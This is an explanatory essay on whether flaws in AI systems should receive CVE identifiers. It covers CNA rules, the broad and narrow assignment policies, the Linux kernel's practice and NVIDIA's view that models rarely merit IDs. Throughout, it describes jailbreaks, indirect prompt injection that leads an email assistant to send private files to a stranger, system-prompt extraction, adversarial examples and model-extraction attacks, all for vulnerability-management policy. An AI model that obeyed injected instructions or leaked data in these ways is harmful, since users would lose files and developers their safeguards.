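# Which flaws in AI systems should receive vulnerability identifiers

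## What vulnerability identifiers are for and how one is assigned

A vulnerability identifier is a public serial number for a single security flaw. The most widely used kind is the CVE ID, such as CVE-2024-3303. It comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, an international effort sponsored by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies, governments and the makers of security tools use CVE IDs to work out which flaws affect their systems and which they have already dealt with. The scheme developed around ordinary software. AI products have less familiar kinds of flaws, and security specialists disagree about which of these should get a CVE ID.

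Two cases show where the disagreement lies. In the first, a user keeps rewording a request until a chatbot writes something its developer trained it to refuse. In the second, a stranger emails someone whose AI assistant reads their inbox. The email contains instructions for the assistant, which follows them and sends the victim's private files to the stranger. Both attackers used only text to get a language model to do something its developer did not want. Which of the two flaws should get an identifier depends on what the identifier is for and what the CVE Program means by a vulnerability.

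### What an identifier does

Before 1999, software flaws had no common names. Two security tools might report the same flaw under different labels, which made their output laborious to compare, according to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024). MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started CVE as a research project to fix this and published 321 records in the first year. The Program still describes the benefit in much the same way, which is that people can be sure when two people or two tools are referring to the same vulnerability.

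Each CVE ID has a CVE record, a short public entry. In 1999 a record held the ID, a brief description and a reference to further reading. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026, now require more. A record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to at least one other public source. Vulnerability scanners, patch-management tools and national databases use these records, so news of a flaw can reach the people who run the affected product even if they have never heard of the researcher who found it.

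A CVE ID does not rank the flaw. Severity has its own measure, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Whoever scores a flaw answers a set of questions about it: whether the attacker can strike over a network, whether he needs an account or some action by the victim, how badly the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score is a good deal less stable than the ID. CVE-2026-123653, a flaw in an open-source product called DeepSeek-Reasonix, scores 5.3 under version 4.0 of CVSS, 6.3 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 2.0. (The record appears in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page on which Luxembourg's computer incident response centre collects CVE records of one type.)

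Some records have no severity score, at least at first. When MITRE assigns IDs for other organisations' products, it tends to put covering more flaws ahead of scoring each one, because scoring a flaw from outside the supplier takes a lot of effort (MITRE, 2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used to add its own score routinely, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April 2026 that the institute would stop doing so where the submitting organisation had already given one. A flaw keeps its ID with or without a score, so being minor is not, on its own, much of a reason to deny it an ID. Some suppliers nevertheless set a "bug bar" and assign IDs only above a certain level of risk, and MITRE describes disputes over such refusals as common.

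An ID doesn't mean that a flaw has been fixed or will be. Under rule 4.2.7, a vulnerability should get an ID whether or not a fix exists. An ID for an unfixed flaw is still useful because the people who run the product can switch off a feature or restrict access while they wait.

CVE has a sister catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and much of the argument about AI depends on the difference between the two. CWE lists weaknesses, which are types of mistakes or properties that can lead to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular product. For example, failing to check the length of an input is a weakness. If that failure lets an attacker take over a specific version of a web server, that version has a vulnerability. Version 5.0 of CWE contains 956 weaknesses, according to CWE's *News & Events* (2026). A CVE record should normally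 cite the CWE entry that explains the vulnerability's cause, and it may cite several.

The weakness catalogue, CWE, has entries specific to AI. CWE-1427 covers products that build language model prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. CWE-1426 covers products that use a generative model without properly checking that its output fits the intended security, content or privacy policy. These entries show that specialists recognise these types of mistake, but they don't establish that a given product containing one should have a CVE ID. By mid-November 2026, CIRCL listed only 29 CVE records that cited CWE-1427.

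### Who assigns them

Until 2016 MITRE assigned nearly every CVE ID. Software flaws became too numerous for that arrangement, and in October 2016 the Program began to spread the work among CVE numbering authorities (CNAs). A CNA is an organisation authorised to assign CVE IDs within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers, the companies or projects that develop or maintain the affected product. Others are research firms, national incident response teams or operators of bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. The Program had a few dozen CNAs in 2016 and 408 by the end of September 2024. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) puts the number at more than 530.

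Organisations called Roots recruit, train and oversee the CNAs. The Roots sit below two Top-Level Roots, MITRE and CISA. The CVE Board, with members from industry and government, approves the rules. A CNA of last resort handles flaws that no other CNA covers, and MITRE runs one for its part of the hierarchy. It assigns identifiers mostly when the supplier is not a CNA, or when someone has successfully disputed a CNA's refusal to assign. Before publishing a record, MITRE checks as far as is practical that there is reasonable evidence of a vulnerability and that the essential details are public. It leaves the finder and supplier to coordinate disclosure.

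The supplier knows its product best and can act fastest, but it also has a commercial interest in how many of its flaws become public, and it usually decides first whether something is a flaw at all. For most software this causes friction only in borderline cases, because engineers broadly agree on what counts as a vulnerability. They do not yet agree on this for language models, so the supplier's first decision matters more.

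CNAs also assign too many IDs to investigate each report at length. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco calculated an average of 174 new CVE IDs a day in the early months of 2026, up from 132 a day in 2025 (*AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

### From report to record

The *Operational Rules* use "MUST" for requirements, "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MAY" for free choices. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, so a CNA can depart from one with good reason without breaking its obligations.

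Suppose a researcher finds the flaw in the email assistant. She reports it to the CNA whose scope fits best, probably the supplier, which has a right of first refusal. Under rule 4.1, the CNA must then determine whether there is a vulnerability. Under rule 4.1.2, conditions or behaviours that lead to no security impact should not count. The CVE Program's examples of a security impact are "an increase in access for an attacker", a decrease in the availability of the target, or some other violation of security policy. The email flaw clearly has such an impact, because it gives a stranger copies of the victim's files, which he could not read before.

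Once the CNA has found a vulnerability, it turns to rule 4.2.2. It should assign a CVE ID if

1. it has reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists,
2. the vulnerability is already public or is likely to become so, and
3. the matter falls within its scope.

The Program lets the CNA judge how much evidence is reasonable. The condition about publicity exists because the scheme is meant to let people talk about known flaws. A CNA may reserve an ID while the supplier works on a fix, but it must reject the ID if nobody ever discloses the vulnerability. Once the CNA discloses an ID it has assigned, it must publish the record within 72 hours.

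None of these conditions concerns severity, which matters only under a further provision of rule 4.2.2. Under that provision, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign it an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the CNA or the supplier needs to act or assess their own risk. The provision concerns flaws that a supplier might prefer to fix quietly. For example, a company that uses the email assistant may well want to know that strangers could read its files last month, even if the supplier has since fixed the service.

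These steps are the same whether or not the product contains AI. Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs from deciding on an assignment solely by the type of technology, and it lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. The Program introduced technology-neutral assignment in an earlier version of the rules. The notes of an October workshop (CVE Program, 2024) announce that assignment is open to cloud, AI and any other technology.

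Under this rule, a supplier cannot reject a report merely by saying that language models are unpredictable and CVE is for software, nor can a researcher claim an ID merely because the product that misbehaved was a language model. The rule does not specify how a CNA should apply the word "vulnerability" to a product whose outputs are all probabilistic. The Program has set up an AI Working Group to look into this. A survey about AI-related vulnerabilities had "surprisingly mixed results", according to January notes from the CVE Program (2025). By October the group had a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get CVE IDs, and the minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record a call for precise guidance on how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

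### What counts as a vulnerability

The Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts, separated by a semicolon. The first is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see data, integrity means that nobody changes data or behaviour without permission, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The Program does not specify whether a flaw must satisfy both parts or only one.

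A security policy sets out who may do what. To find that somebody has violated one, a CNA has to know which party the policy restrains and what that party could do legitimately. An administrator who reads every mailbox on a company's server may be doing her job, while a visitor who does the same has broken in, even though the files, server and software are identical. The half of the definition that refers to policy therefore depends on what security engineers usually call a threat model: who the attacker is, what access he starts with, what he wants, and which boundaries the product should hold against him. A security boundary is a line the product is meant to enforce between what a party may and may not read, change or run.

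The half about harm also requires a threat model. Confidentiality always means keeping information from someone. The Program's own example of an impact is an increase in an attacker's access, which can't be identified without stating what the attacker could already do.

Other rules make the same assumption. Under rule 4.1.4, physical attacks should not count as vulnerabilities unless the product has a feature, claim or policy that defends against them. A thief who steals a laptop has not exposed a vulnerability, but he has if he gets round a feature that deletes the laptop's data after a number of failed logins, because the supplier undertook to defend against that. Under rule 4.1.3.5, if an authorised user makes a well-documented change to the default settings and the product becomes less safe, the CNA should not find a vulnerability. Another rule, on ways round "inherently imperfect" detection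 techniques, matters a great deal for chatbots.

Some CNAs write the boundary down in advance. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, which cover packages for a family of programming languages, treat functions that developers mark as internal as outside the "supported security boundary of the product". On these criteria, if a researcher can cause a problem only by calling such a function directly, the product never promised to protect against it.

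The word "implicit" in the definition helps with the email assistant, because everyone concerned takes for granted that strangers may not read customers' files, even if the supplier never wrote that down. It helps less with the chatbot. The developer has set out what the chatbot should refuse, often in a published document, and the user has got round those rules. But a CNA cannot tell from the definition whether rules about what a chatbot may write count as a *security* policy.

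### Models, applications and attacks on them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets them through training, and they determine how the model continues a given text. The weights alone can only produce text. An application is the software around them. It assembles the text the model receives, including the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"). It may also fetch documents or web pages, store information from earlier conversations, check who the user is, and pass the model's output to tools that send email or run code. Thousands of applications from different suppliers can use the same model.

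The distinction between application and model matters for CVE IDs because a record has to name a product, and because suppliers repair the two differently. A supplier can usually fix an application like any other program, but changing a model's weights means further training, with results that are hard to predict. In the email case, the model mistook a stranger's text for an instruction, but the files leaked because an application had given the model access to them and a means of sending them out. According to the CVE Board minutes, the AI Working Group has stressed that most issues arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves, though the minutes give no figures to support this judgement. The catalogue of weaknesses is less definite about where the fault lies. Its entry for CWE-1427 at CIRCL lists training among the stages at which the weakness can enter a product,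 along with design, configuration and the integration of the model into other software.

The two attacks from the opening are called a jailbreak and prompt injection. A jailbreak is input a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or the user. It works because the model receives everything as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey.

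Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the input into the application. In CVE-2026-126767, for example, a logged-in user could get the chat assistant in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, to disclose its hidden system prompt. VulnCheck, a CNA, assigned the ID in November 2026 and gave the flaw a CVSS score of 5.3, which is medium severity. Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker places the input in content that the model reads on a victim's behalf, such as an email or a web page, as happened with the email assistant.

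Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap. In both, a user types something that overrides what the developer intended, and a single message can be both. A more useful distinction for a CNA is whether the user is the attacker or the victim. In a jailbreak, the person who receives the forbidden text asked for it. In an indirect injection, somebody outside the conversation gains something at the expense of somebody inside it, a pattern security engineers know from thirty years of malicious attachments and web pages. The mapping advice for CWE-1427 partly reflects this distinction. According to that advice, the root cause of an indirect injection or a jailbreak might be a different weakness.

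The distinction between them does not determine which flaws have CVE IDs. The REMS flaw was a direct injection by a user with a valid login, and it has an ID. So does CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the code-hosting platform GitLab. According to the record at CIRCL, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task list that outsiders should not see. The boundary is easy to identify in the GitLab case, but the REMS flaw leaked the assistant's own instructions. According to its record, this is a concern because those instructions help an attacker prepare further injections.

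### The broad and the narrow policy

Positions on which AI flaws should receive identifiers range between two policies. Under the broad policy, a CNA should assign an identifier to any security-relevant weakness, whatever the attacker model. The narrow policy also requires someone to have shown that a realistic attacker can cross a security boundary.

The email assistant's flaw gets a CVE ID under either policy, provided the researcher has demonstrated the attack. The chatbot's flaw gets one under the broad policy, because a model whose refusals users can bypass has a weakness that affects security in at least some of its uses. Under the narrow policy, it gets one only if someone can name the boundary the user crossed, and the developer's preference that the model refuse does not count as a boundary.

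The definition of a vulnerability in the *Operational Rules* is closer to the narrow policy, because it requires a weakness that someone can exploit in a product, not just any weakness. Supporters of the broad policy have to read "security policy" generously or argue for a change in the rules. But the Program has left them some room, since the test of security impact in rule 4.1.2 is only a recommendation, and under rule 4.4.3 a CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should "err on the side of assignment".

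The CVE Program's more recent *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* leans the other way. It sets conditions for AI companies that want to assign CVE IDs to the flaws they discover, often with the help of their own models. These companies must not assign an ID if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or "lacks meaningful real-world security relevance", which is in effect a threat-model test. Any disclosed vulnerability that meets the Program's criteria should get an ID regardless of its severity, so a flaw that allows a realistic attack still qualifies if the attack does little damage. The pilot binds only participating companies, for an initial six months, and supplements the general rules without replacing them.

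## The case for identifying any security-relevant weakness

Supporters of the broad policy think a CNA should be able to give a weakness an ID without first working out who might exploit it. They argue that assigning an ID takes little effort, while leaving a weakness without one can do a lot of harm. They also argue that guesses about attackers go out of date, that the people who deploy a product know better than the CNA how exposed they are, and that attackers combine small weaknesses into serious attacks. The Linux kernel project has put much of this into practice since 2024. The fullest treatment for machine learning is a thought experiment from 2020.

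### The argument from naming

On this argument, a CVE ID is only a name for a flaw, although a supplier may treat it as a criticism of its product. According to the CVE Program's (2026) notes of a July 2026 forum, Jerry Gamblin, by then at Empirical Security, argued that CVE exists to solve a naming problem and that growth in the catalogue does not prove that defenders are losing control. Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable added that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first. That depends on whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and whether they can reach it in the organisation's own systems. A CNA that withholds an ID because an attack seems unlikely is therefore setting priorities for thousands of organisations without knowing their circumstances.

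A flaw without an ID can be left out of vulnerability tracking, patching and scanning, even if researchers have written about it widely. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database requires a CVE ID for every entry. When federal security rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the database". Commercial scanners often identify a product's version and look up the CVE IDs that apply to it.

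A mistaken ID is also easier to correct than a missing one. A CNA can reject a published record if it later decides there was no vulnerability, merge it with another record, or mark it as disputed and explain why. No comparable procedure exists for a flaw that never received an ID. Researchers keep describing it under different labels, which is the problem CVE was created to solve.

The CVE Program accepts part of this reasoning. Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that still cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable good-faith effort should assign an ID, so that people can "identify and discuss" the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus develops about such an issue, rule 4.4.4 requires the Program to consider updating its rules. An ID for a borderline case can therefore help settle how CNAs should treat similar cases, which is useful for AI because CNAs face many borderline cases there and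 have little precedent.

However, rule 4.4.3 applies only when a CNA can't reach a clear decision. If a CNA has examined a report and concluded that the behaviour has no security impact, the rule doesn't require it to assign an ID. The rule also doesn't cover weaknesses in general, because the CNA must first have tried to establish whether there is a vulnerability.

The claim that assigning an ID takes little effort is also weaker than it looks, because the scanners and patching mandates that make a missing ID a problem also mean that every new ID creates work for somebody. Many organisations require their staff to promptly fix any vulnerability with a CVE ID, and if no fix exists, the staff have to document an exception or stop using the product. Participants in the July forum described triage as their main bottleneck. Assigning an ID takes the CNA little effort, but the total work it creates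 depends on how easily the people who receive it can set it aside.

### Attacker models go out of date

To show that a realistic attacker can exploit a flaw, a researcher has to say what attackers can do and what they can access. Both change, and rule 4.1.13 lets CNAs treat "sociotechnical and other changes over time" as creating new vulnerabilities or new types of vulnerabilities. One of the Program's examples is CVE-2004-2761, which concerns MD5, an algorithm that reduces a file to a short fingerprint. As computers became more powerful, it became practical to produce two different files with the same fingerprint, so programs could no longer rely on MD5 to detect forgeries. Another example, CVE-2020-29380, reflects a change in attitudes rather than technology, as engineers no longer accept protocols that send data unencrypted.

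Allen Householder, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, notes that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities until someone invented the aeroplane, even though the buildings themselves did not change. Similarly, Spring and colleagues write that image classifiers had no vulnerability involving stickers on stop signs until someone put the classifiers in self-driving cars.

Language models can quickly be put to new uses, and a weakness that is harmless in one may be exploitable in another. Suppose a model tends to follow instructions it finds in documents. While people use it only to summarise their own notes, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) might reasonably find no attacker to worry about. A year later, another supplier connects the same model to an email account, and strangers can exploit the tendency to access the inbox. If the CNA had assigned an ID at the start, the second supplier would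 have been more likely to learn of the problem before building the product.

Researchers' own assumptions about attackers are also often unreliable. Much academic work on attacking machine learning assumes that the attacker can make only small changes to an input, because this limit makes the mathematics manageable. Spring and colleagues pointed out that the limit seldom holds in real computer systems, where an attacker who can alter a file at all can usually alter it as much as he likes. If CNAs relied on the academic assumption, they could dismiss a flaw that a less constrained attacker would exploit. But the criticism also supports the narrow policy, because it suggests that many published attacks have never been tested under realistic conditions.

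Rule 4.1.13 permits a new determination after circumstances change, so a CNA could refuse an ID today and assign one when the threat becomes real, but this depends on somebody noticing the change. Cryptographers were watching MD5, a well-known algorithm. It's less clear who would revisit a rejected report about a language model each time a supplier connected the model to a new tool. The argument from change is therefore strongest for flaws in components that many products share, and much weaker for flaws in a single application when the supplier controls the environment it runs in.

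### The Linux kernel as a working example

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and runs on phones, servers, cars and industrial machinery. The project became a CNA in February 2024. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable because the kernel sits at the base of the system, but this is often not evident when a developer fixes the bug. The CVE team is therefore "overly cautious" and assigns an ID to any bug fix it identifies as potentially relevant to security. Users have to work out for themselves whether an ID applies to them because, as the team writes, "we do not know your use case".

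Jones (2024), a member of the team, makes the argument about deployers' knowledge in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*. He explains that a flaw attackers cannot reach on one platform may be trivial to exploit on another. Because people can configure the kernel in so many ways, he considers it infeasible to give each flaw a general rating for reachability and severity. He adds that even a flaw of provably low risk could be one step in a longer attack.

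At the July 2026 forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys also raised the concern about chained attacks. He argued that weaknesses can matter more in combination and that CVE information should better show how they connect. The REMS flaw is an AI example, since the system prompt it leaked could help an attacker with further injections. Without a common name for the first step, defenders would find it harder to describe the whole attack.

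The kernel policy is narrower than its reputation suggests. Jones reported that the team had assigned 863 IDs from 16,514 commits (recorded changes to the code), or about 5%. He looks for types of bugs that attackers have long exploited, such as memory corruption, data leaks and crashes. A fix for a broken LED driver would not qualify. At first, all three members of the team reviewed and voted on every change to the stable kernel. A change with three votes in favour received an ID, and one with two went to a second review. By June 2024 the team had withdrawn 65 IDs after outsiders challenged them.

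The Linux kernel project went from issuing no CVE IDs to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025, according to a post by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*. His figures for the first half of 2026, which Linuxiac reproduced in *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026), put Linux first with 2,308 CVE IDs. He takes the number as evidence of responsible reporting, not of poor security.

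Companies that distribute Linux, and teams that maintain it for large organisations, complained that so many IDs would overwhelm the staff who had to review them. Some in the kernel community replied that these companies, especially those that charge for the service, should have been reviewing all the fixes in the stable kernel anyway. Under the old system, many maintainers applied only the fixes with CVE IDs and assumed this kept them secure. Jones, who admits he did this to some extent himself, says they missed hundreds of security-related fixes.

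This is a good answer to the complaint, but it does not fully apply to AI. The kernel team tells users to install every stable release in full, so users who follow its advice are protected even if they never read a CVE record. The team also assigns IDs automatically only once a fix is available, and it tracks each ID by the commit that fixed the flaw. Users of a language model have no equivalent, because often no update removes the flaw, and a new version of the model may behave differently in ways unrelated to security. Deployers also need to know what is in a product to judge their exposure. The kernel's source code is public, but suppliers of proprietary AI products rarely disclose which model or algorithm they use.

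Some evidence suggests that users can filter kernel IDs with little effort. In July 2026, Sultan used a language model to sort through all 481 kernel CVE IDs published since the start of the month (*Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, 2026). None appeared to be an industry-wide emergency, although some less common set-ups were at risk. A language model generated the report, so it is better evidence that filtering takes little effort than that the filtering is accurate.

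The kernel developers have begun to define more strictly which bug reports they treat as vulnerabilities. In May 2026, Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed a statement of the kernel's threat model because automated tools were producing security reports that were mostly about ordinary bugs. The resulting page, *The Linux Kernel threat model* in the Linux kernel documentation, sets out the protections the kernel guarantees and lists problems that do not count as vulnerabilities. If an attacker can use a bug to break one protection only after breaking another, the developers class it as "only" a weakness. They do the same with a way round one of the kernel's extra defences if nobody can demonstrate a path to an exploit.

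This is hard to reconcile with Jones's point about stepping stones. He defended broad assignment with bugs in mind that are useful only in the later stages of an attack, but under the threat model such a bug isn't a vulnerability on its own. The page does not mention CVE IDs, so it may not have changed which fixes receive them. Still, developers on the project best known for broad assignment found that they needed a threat model to cope with incoming reports.

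### A machine-learning flaw in six stages

The kernel is an example of broad assignment for conventional code. In a thought experiment presented in October 2020, Spring and colleagues asked what would follow if flaws in machine learning got CVE IDs. All four authors worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, two of them in its CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates responses to vulnerabilities and is a CNA. Their paper predates the general use of chatbots built on language models and deals mostly with classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into categories.

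Their main example is a flaw that CERT/CC had already published under its own number, VU#425163, without a CVE ID. Developers train most classifiers by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. An attacker can craft an input, called an adversarial example, that makes such a classifier give a wrong answer, often one the attacker has chosen. For example, a patterned T-shirt can stop a camera system from detecting its wearer. The team took the flaw through the six services that make up vulnerability management.

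The way flaws are discovered would change little. Researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014, and they would now count as people who find vulnerabilities. Deciding how many flaws they have found is difficult. CVE rules treat flaws as separate if they can be fixed independently. A fault in the training algorithm can't be fixed separately in each model, so every model trained with that algorithm would seem to share one ID.

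At intake, analysts review the report and usually estimate its severity. The team tried this with version 3.1 of CVSS, which scores the reasonable worst case. An attacker could plausibly strike over a network, automate the attack, and need neither an account nor any action by the victim. The effects could spread beyond the classifier to whatever it controls, such as a car, which could crash. Even with confidentiality set to "none", the flaw scored 10.0, the maximum. The team doubted that this score was sensible and suspected the scoring system was at fault. An algorithm has so many possible uses that a worst case is easy to find and is of very little use to a particular user.

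Analysis covers finding the cause of the flaw, developing countermeasures and identifying which systems have it. Academic researchers were already working on the cause. But nobody knew how to remove the flaw, so the available countermeasures were workarounds, such as limiting what an attacker can feed to the classifier. Organisations also generally keep no inventory of the algorithms in their products.

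The process comes closest to failing at coordination, when a coordinator normally tells the affected suppliers privately and gives them time to respond. In this case, the flaw had been public for years, nobody owned the algorithm, and there was no list of the products that used it. The team expected the original researchers to be puzzled that anyone would assign an ID at that point, and hoped only that it might start conversations between two groups of specialists who had little contact.

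Security researchers generally warn the supplier before they publish a flaw. Machine-learning researchers tend to publish at once, without warning the people who develop or use the algorithm. The team thought these disclosure norms would almost certainly conflict and did not try to predict the outcome.

In the last stage, **response**, organisations find their vulnerable systems and act on them. Simple scans would probably not detect the flaw, so staff would have to track affected systems largely by hand, or the ID might have no practical effect. Even after identifying the vulnerable systems, they would have no fix to apply. The team still saw some use in this, because owners might discover that they had taken on more risk than they realised, and then add safeguards or reconsider whether they needed the system.

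Most of these failures happen because there is no owner, inventory or fix, not because anyone doubts that the attack works. This limits what the broad policy can achieve for AI, since giving a problem a common name through an ID doesn't make anyone responsible for solving it.

The team then checked the flaw against version 3.0 of the CVE rules, then in force, and concluded that it deserved an ID. Several of the authors and analysts at CERT/CC still thought it would be better as an entry in CWE, the catalogue of weaknesses. They worried that nobody owned the algorithm, that some trained models are less exposed than others to attacker-controlled input, and that organisations would have a duty to fix something that had no fix. The paper makes no final recommendation, and its reading of the rules is now dated. In 2020 the Program said it did "not adhere to a strict definition of a vulnerability",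 but a CNA must now apply the definition and the recommended test of security impact in the current rules.

### Whether the broad policy has a stopping point

The most serious objection to the broad policy is that every machine-learning system has security-relevant weaknesses. A second thought experiment in the 2020 paper assigns IDs to individual trained models instead of to the algorithm. As of 2020, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every machine-learning system would have been released with at least one open ID.

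The team didn't think this was necessarily bad, because it would warn people to take care when using such models for anything that affects security. They expected at most several hundred more IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 for all products in 2019, though this estimate predates the spread of language models. They also worried that researchers might share fewer models if they saw an ID as a mark against their work.

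The main difficulty, more than the number of IDs, is that an ID is useful only if it distinguishes one thing from others. If every model carries an ID for the same property, that ID cannot help a deployer choose between two models, and updating to a new version doesn't clear it. CWE already describes such properties. Its entry for poor handling of adversarial inputs, CWE-1039, predates the 2020 paper. Taken literally, "any security-relevant weakness" would make the vulnerability list a longer and less orderly copy of CWE.

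Supporters can reply that the existing rules already stop this. A record must name an affected product, and the CNA needs reasonable evidence that the weakness exists in that product. A general observation that neural networks are easy to fool meets neither condition. Rule 4.2.14 also limits duplication where one product inherits a flaw by using the functions of another. The CNA must assign a single ID for all the affected products if there is no secure way to use those functions, and otherwise a separate ID for each product known to use them insecurely. A property common to all uses of a model would therefore get at most one ID, and further IDs would go to applications whose suppliers could have avoided the problem.

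One precedent is the CVE record for a flaw in MD5, an algorithm that many products used. Another is CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". The use of a trained model caused no difficulty because there was a named product, a supplier able to act and an obvious security purpose.

MD5 is an imperfect precedent for assigning an ID to gradient descent. A standards body had published MD5, and developers could replace it with a stronger algorithm. Spring and colleagues found no owner for gradient descent, and people who rely on trained models have no comparable substitute. A single ID for the whole technique would warn users once and then stay open indefinitely.

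The reply therefore works, but it commits supporters to a narrower position than the slogan. They have to require a particular product and a security impact, which already implies a rudimentary attacker model. They can still reject the demand that a researcher prove a complete attack under realistic conditions before the flaw gets an identifier. This version of the policy is most persuasive when the CNA can see how an attacker might benefit from a specific flaw in an application or a widely shared component, but cannot tell how many deployments are exposed. A CWE entry is better suited to a property that every model has.

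## The case for requiring a realistic attacker and a broken security boundary

Supporters of the narrow policy argue that each new CVE ID creates work for staff, who have to find out whether they run the product, whether the flaw affects them and what to do about it. This work is worthwhile only if somebody can act on the record, so the record has to identify an attacker, a path to the flaw, the security boundary crossed and a remedy.

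A record of the email assistant's flaw could supply all four. The attacker is anyone who can send the victim an email, the path is the text of the message, and the boundary is between strangers and the victim's files. Until the supplier fixes the product, the remedy is to stop the assistant from sending anything out. If the record instead described the underlying model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in documents, it would be accurate, but a security team could not learn from it whether strangers could exploit the team's own systems or which setting to change.

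### What makes a record useful

The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation already applies such a policy to ordinary software. It assigns an ID only if the flaw is in a released product, an outsider could realistically exploit it, exploiting it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the flaw violates a security property the product is meant to enforce. The foundation also considers whether the problem affects users who follow the documentation, and whether changing the product itself would fix it. Under these criteria, a function that crashes on bad input has a bug, which becomes a vulnerability if someone on the other side of a trust boundary, such as a visitor to a website, can trigger the crash.

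Reports that ignore such questions take a lot of work to handle. According to the CVE Program, participants at the July 2026 forum complained about reports with no demonstrated security impact and findings that disregarded the product's threat model. Some said the number of reports had increased tenfold or more. The forum was about flaws that AI tools find in software, so these complaints are evidence of the work that loose claims create in general, but little evidence about flaws in AI systems.

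It also helps the narrow policy less than it seems to. Under any policy, somebody has to read a bad report before rejecting it, and checking whether a flaw is exploitable takes time. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that engineers can spend longer checking this than they would need to fix the flaw. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub made a similar point in August, according to Cybersecurity Dive, saying that when a report is convincing enough, it may be easier to fix the suspected flaw than to keep investigating. Both were talking about code that engineers can repair quickly. People who deploy a language model usually can't repair it and can only limit what attackers can reach through it, and to do that they need to know how an attack would work.

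The demand for a remedy should be read loosely. Unfixed flaws also qualify for IDs, so workarounds have to count as remedies, and some IDs don't call for even a workaround. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 11 December discuss "No Action CVEs", which Google adopted after a similar initiative by Microsoft in June 2024. They cover flaws in cloud services that may pose a risk although customers have nothing to install or change. A customer may still want to check whether anybody took its data before the supplier fixed the service. The narrow policy can cover these records if "action" includes checking whether one was exposed in the past, which also requires knowing who the attacker was and what he could reach.

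### NVIDIA's argument about models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (September 2025) applies this reasoning to AI in detail. NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for running AI models, argues that IDs should generally go to applications and frameworks, not to individual models. A framework is general-purpose software that loads a model's weights and runs the model. NVIDIA regards the weights as a static file of numbers and says the vulnerabilities are in the code around them, which manages users' sessions, handles data and reads files.

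It sorts most proposed CVEs for models into three categories:

1. flaws in the application or framework, such as insecure handling of sessions;
2. supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights, poisoned training data or a compromised site from which people download models;
3. statistical behaviours of models, such as memorising training data, showing bias or misreading adversarial inputs.

Flaws in the surrounding software should get IDs under that software's name. NVIDIA would leave supply-chain problems to other safeguards, such as checks on where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. It does not consider statistical behaviours to be vulnerabilities under the CVE Program's definition, and expects application designers to account for them.

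NVIDIA asks two questions to decide whether a model should nevertheless get an ID. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific enough to this model that an ID would help users identify and fix it, rather than merely restate that all models are open to a certain type of attack? NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases.

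It then considers the main types of attack in turn. In an extraction attack, someone queries a model many times to copy its weights or build an imitation. Because the model has only answered queries, NVIDIA blames the service for allowing unlimited queries or returning too much detail, such as the numerical score the model gives each possible next word.

Other attacks reveal training data. An attacker may work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, or get the model to reproduce text it has memorised. NVIDIA again says that the model is behaving as expected and that the safeguards belong in the surrounding system. It takes the same view of adversarial inputs, which it says include both altered stop signs and jailbreaks. In its view, the model is applying its parameters as trained, and the application is at fault for failing to detect or limit hostile queries.

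Malicious model files attack the software that opens them. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when a framework loads the file. NVIDIA attributes this risk to the format and the framework, because converting the model to a safe format or changing frameworks removes it.

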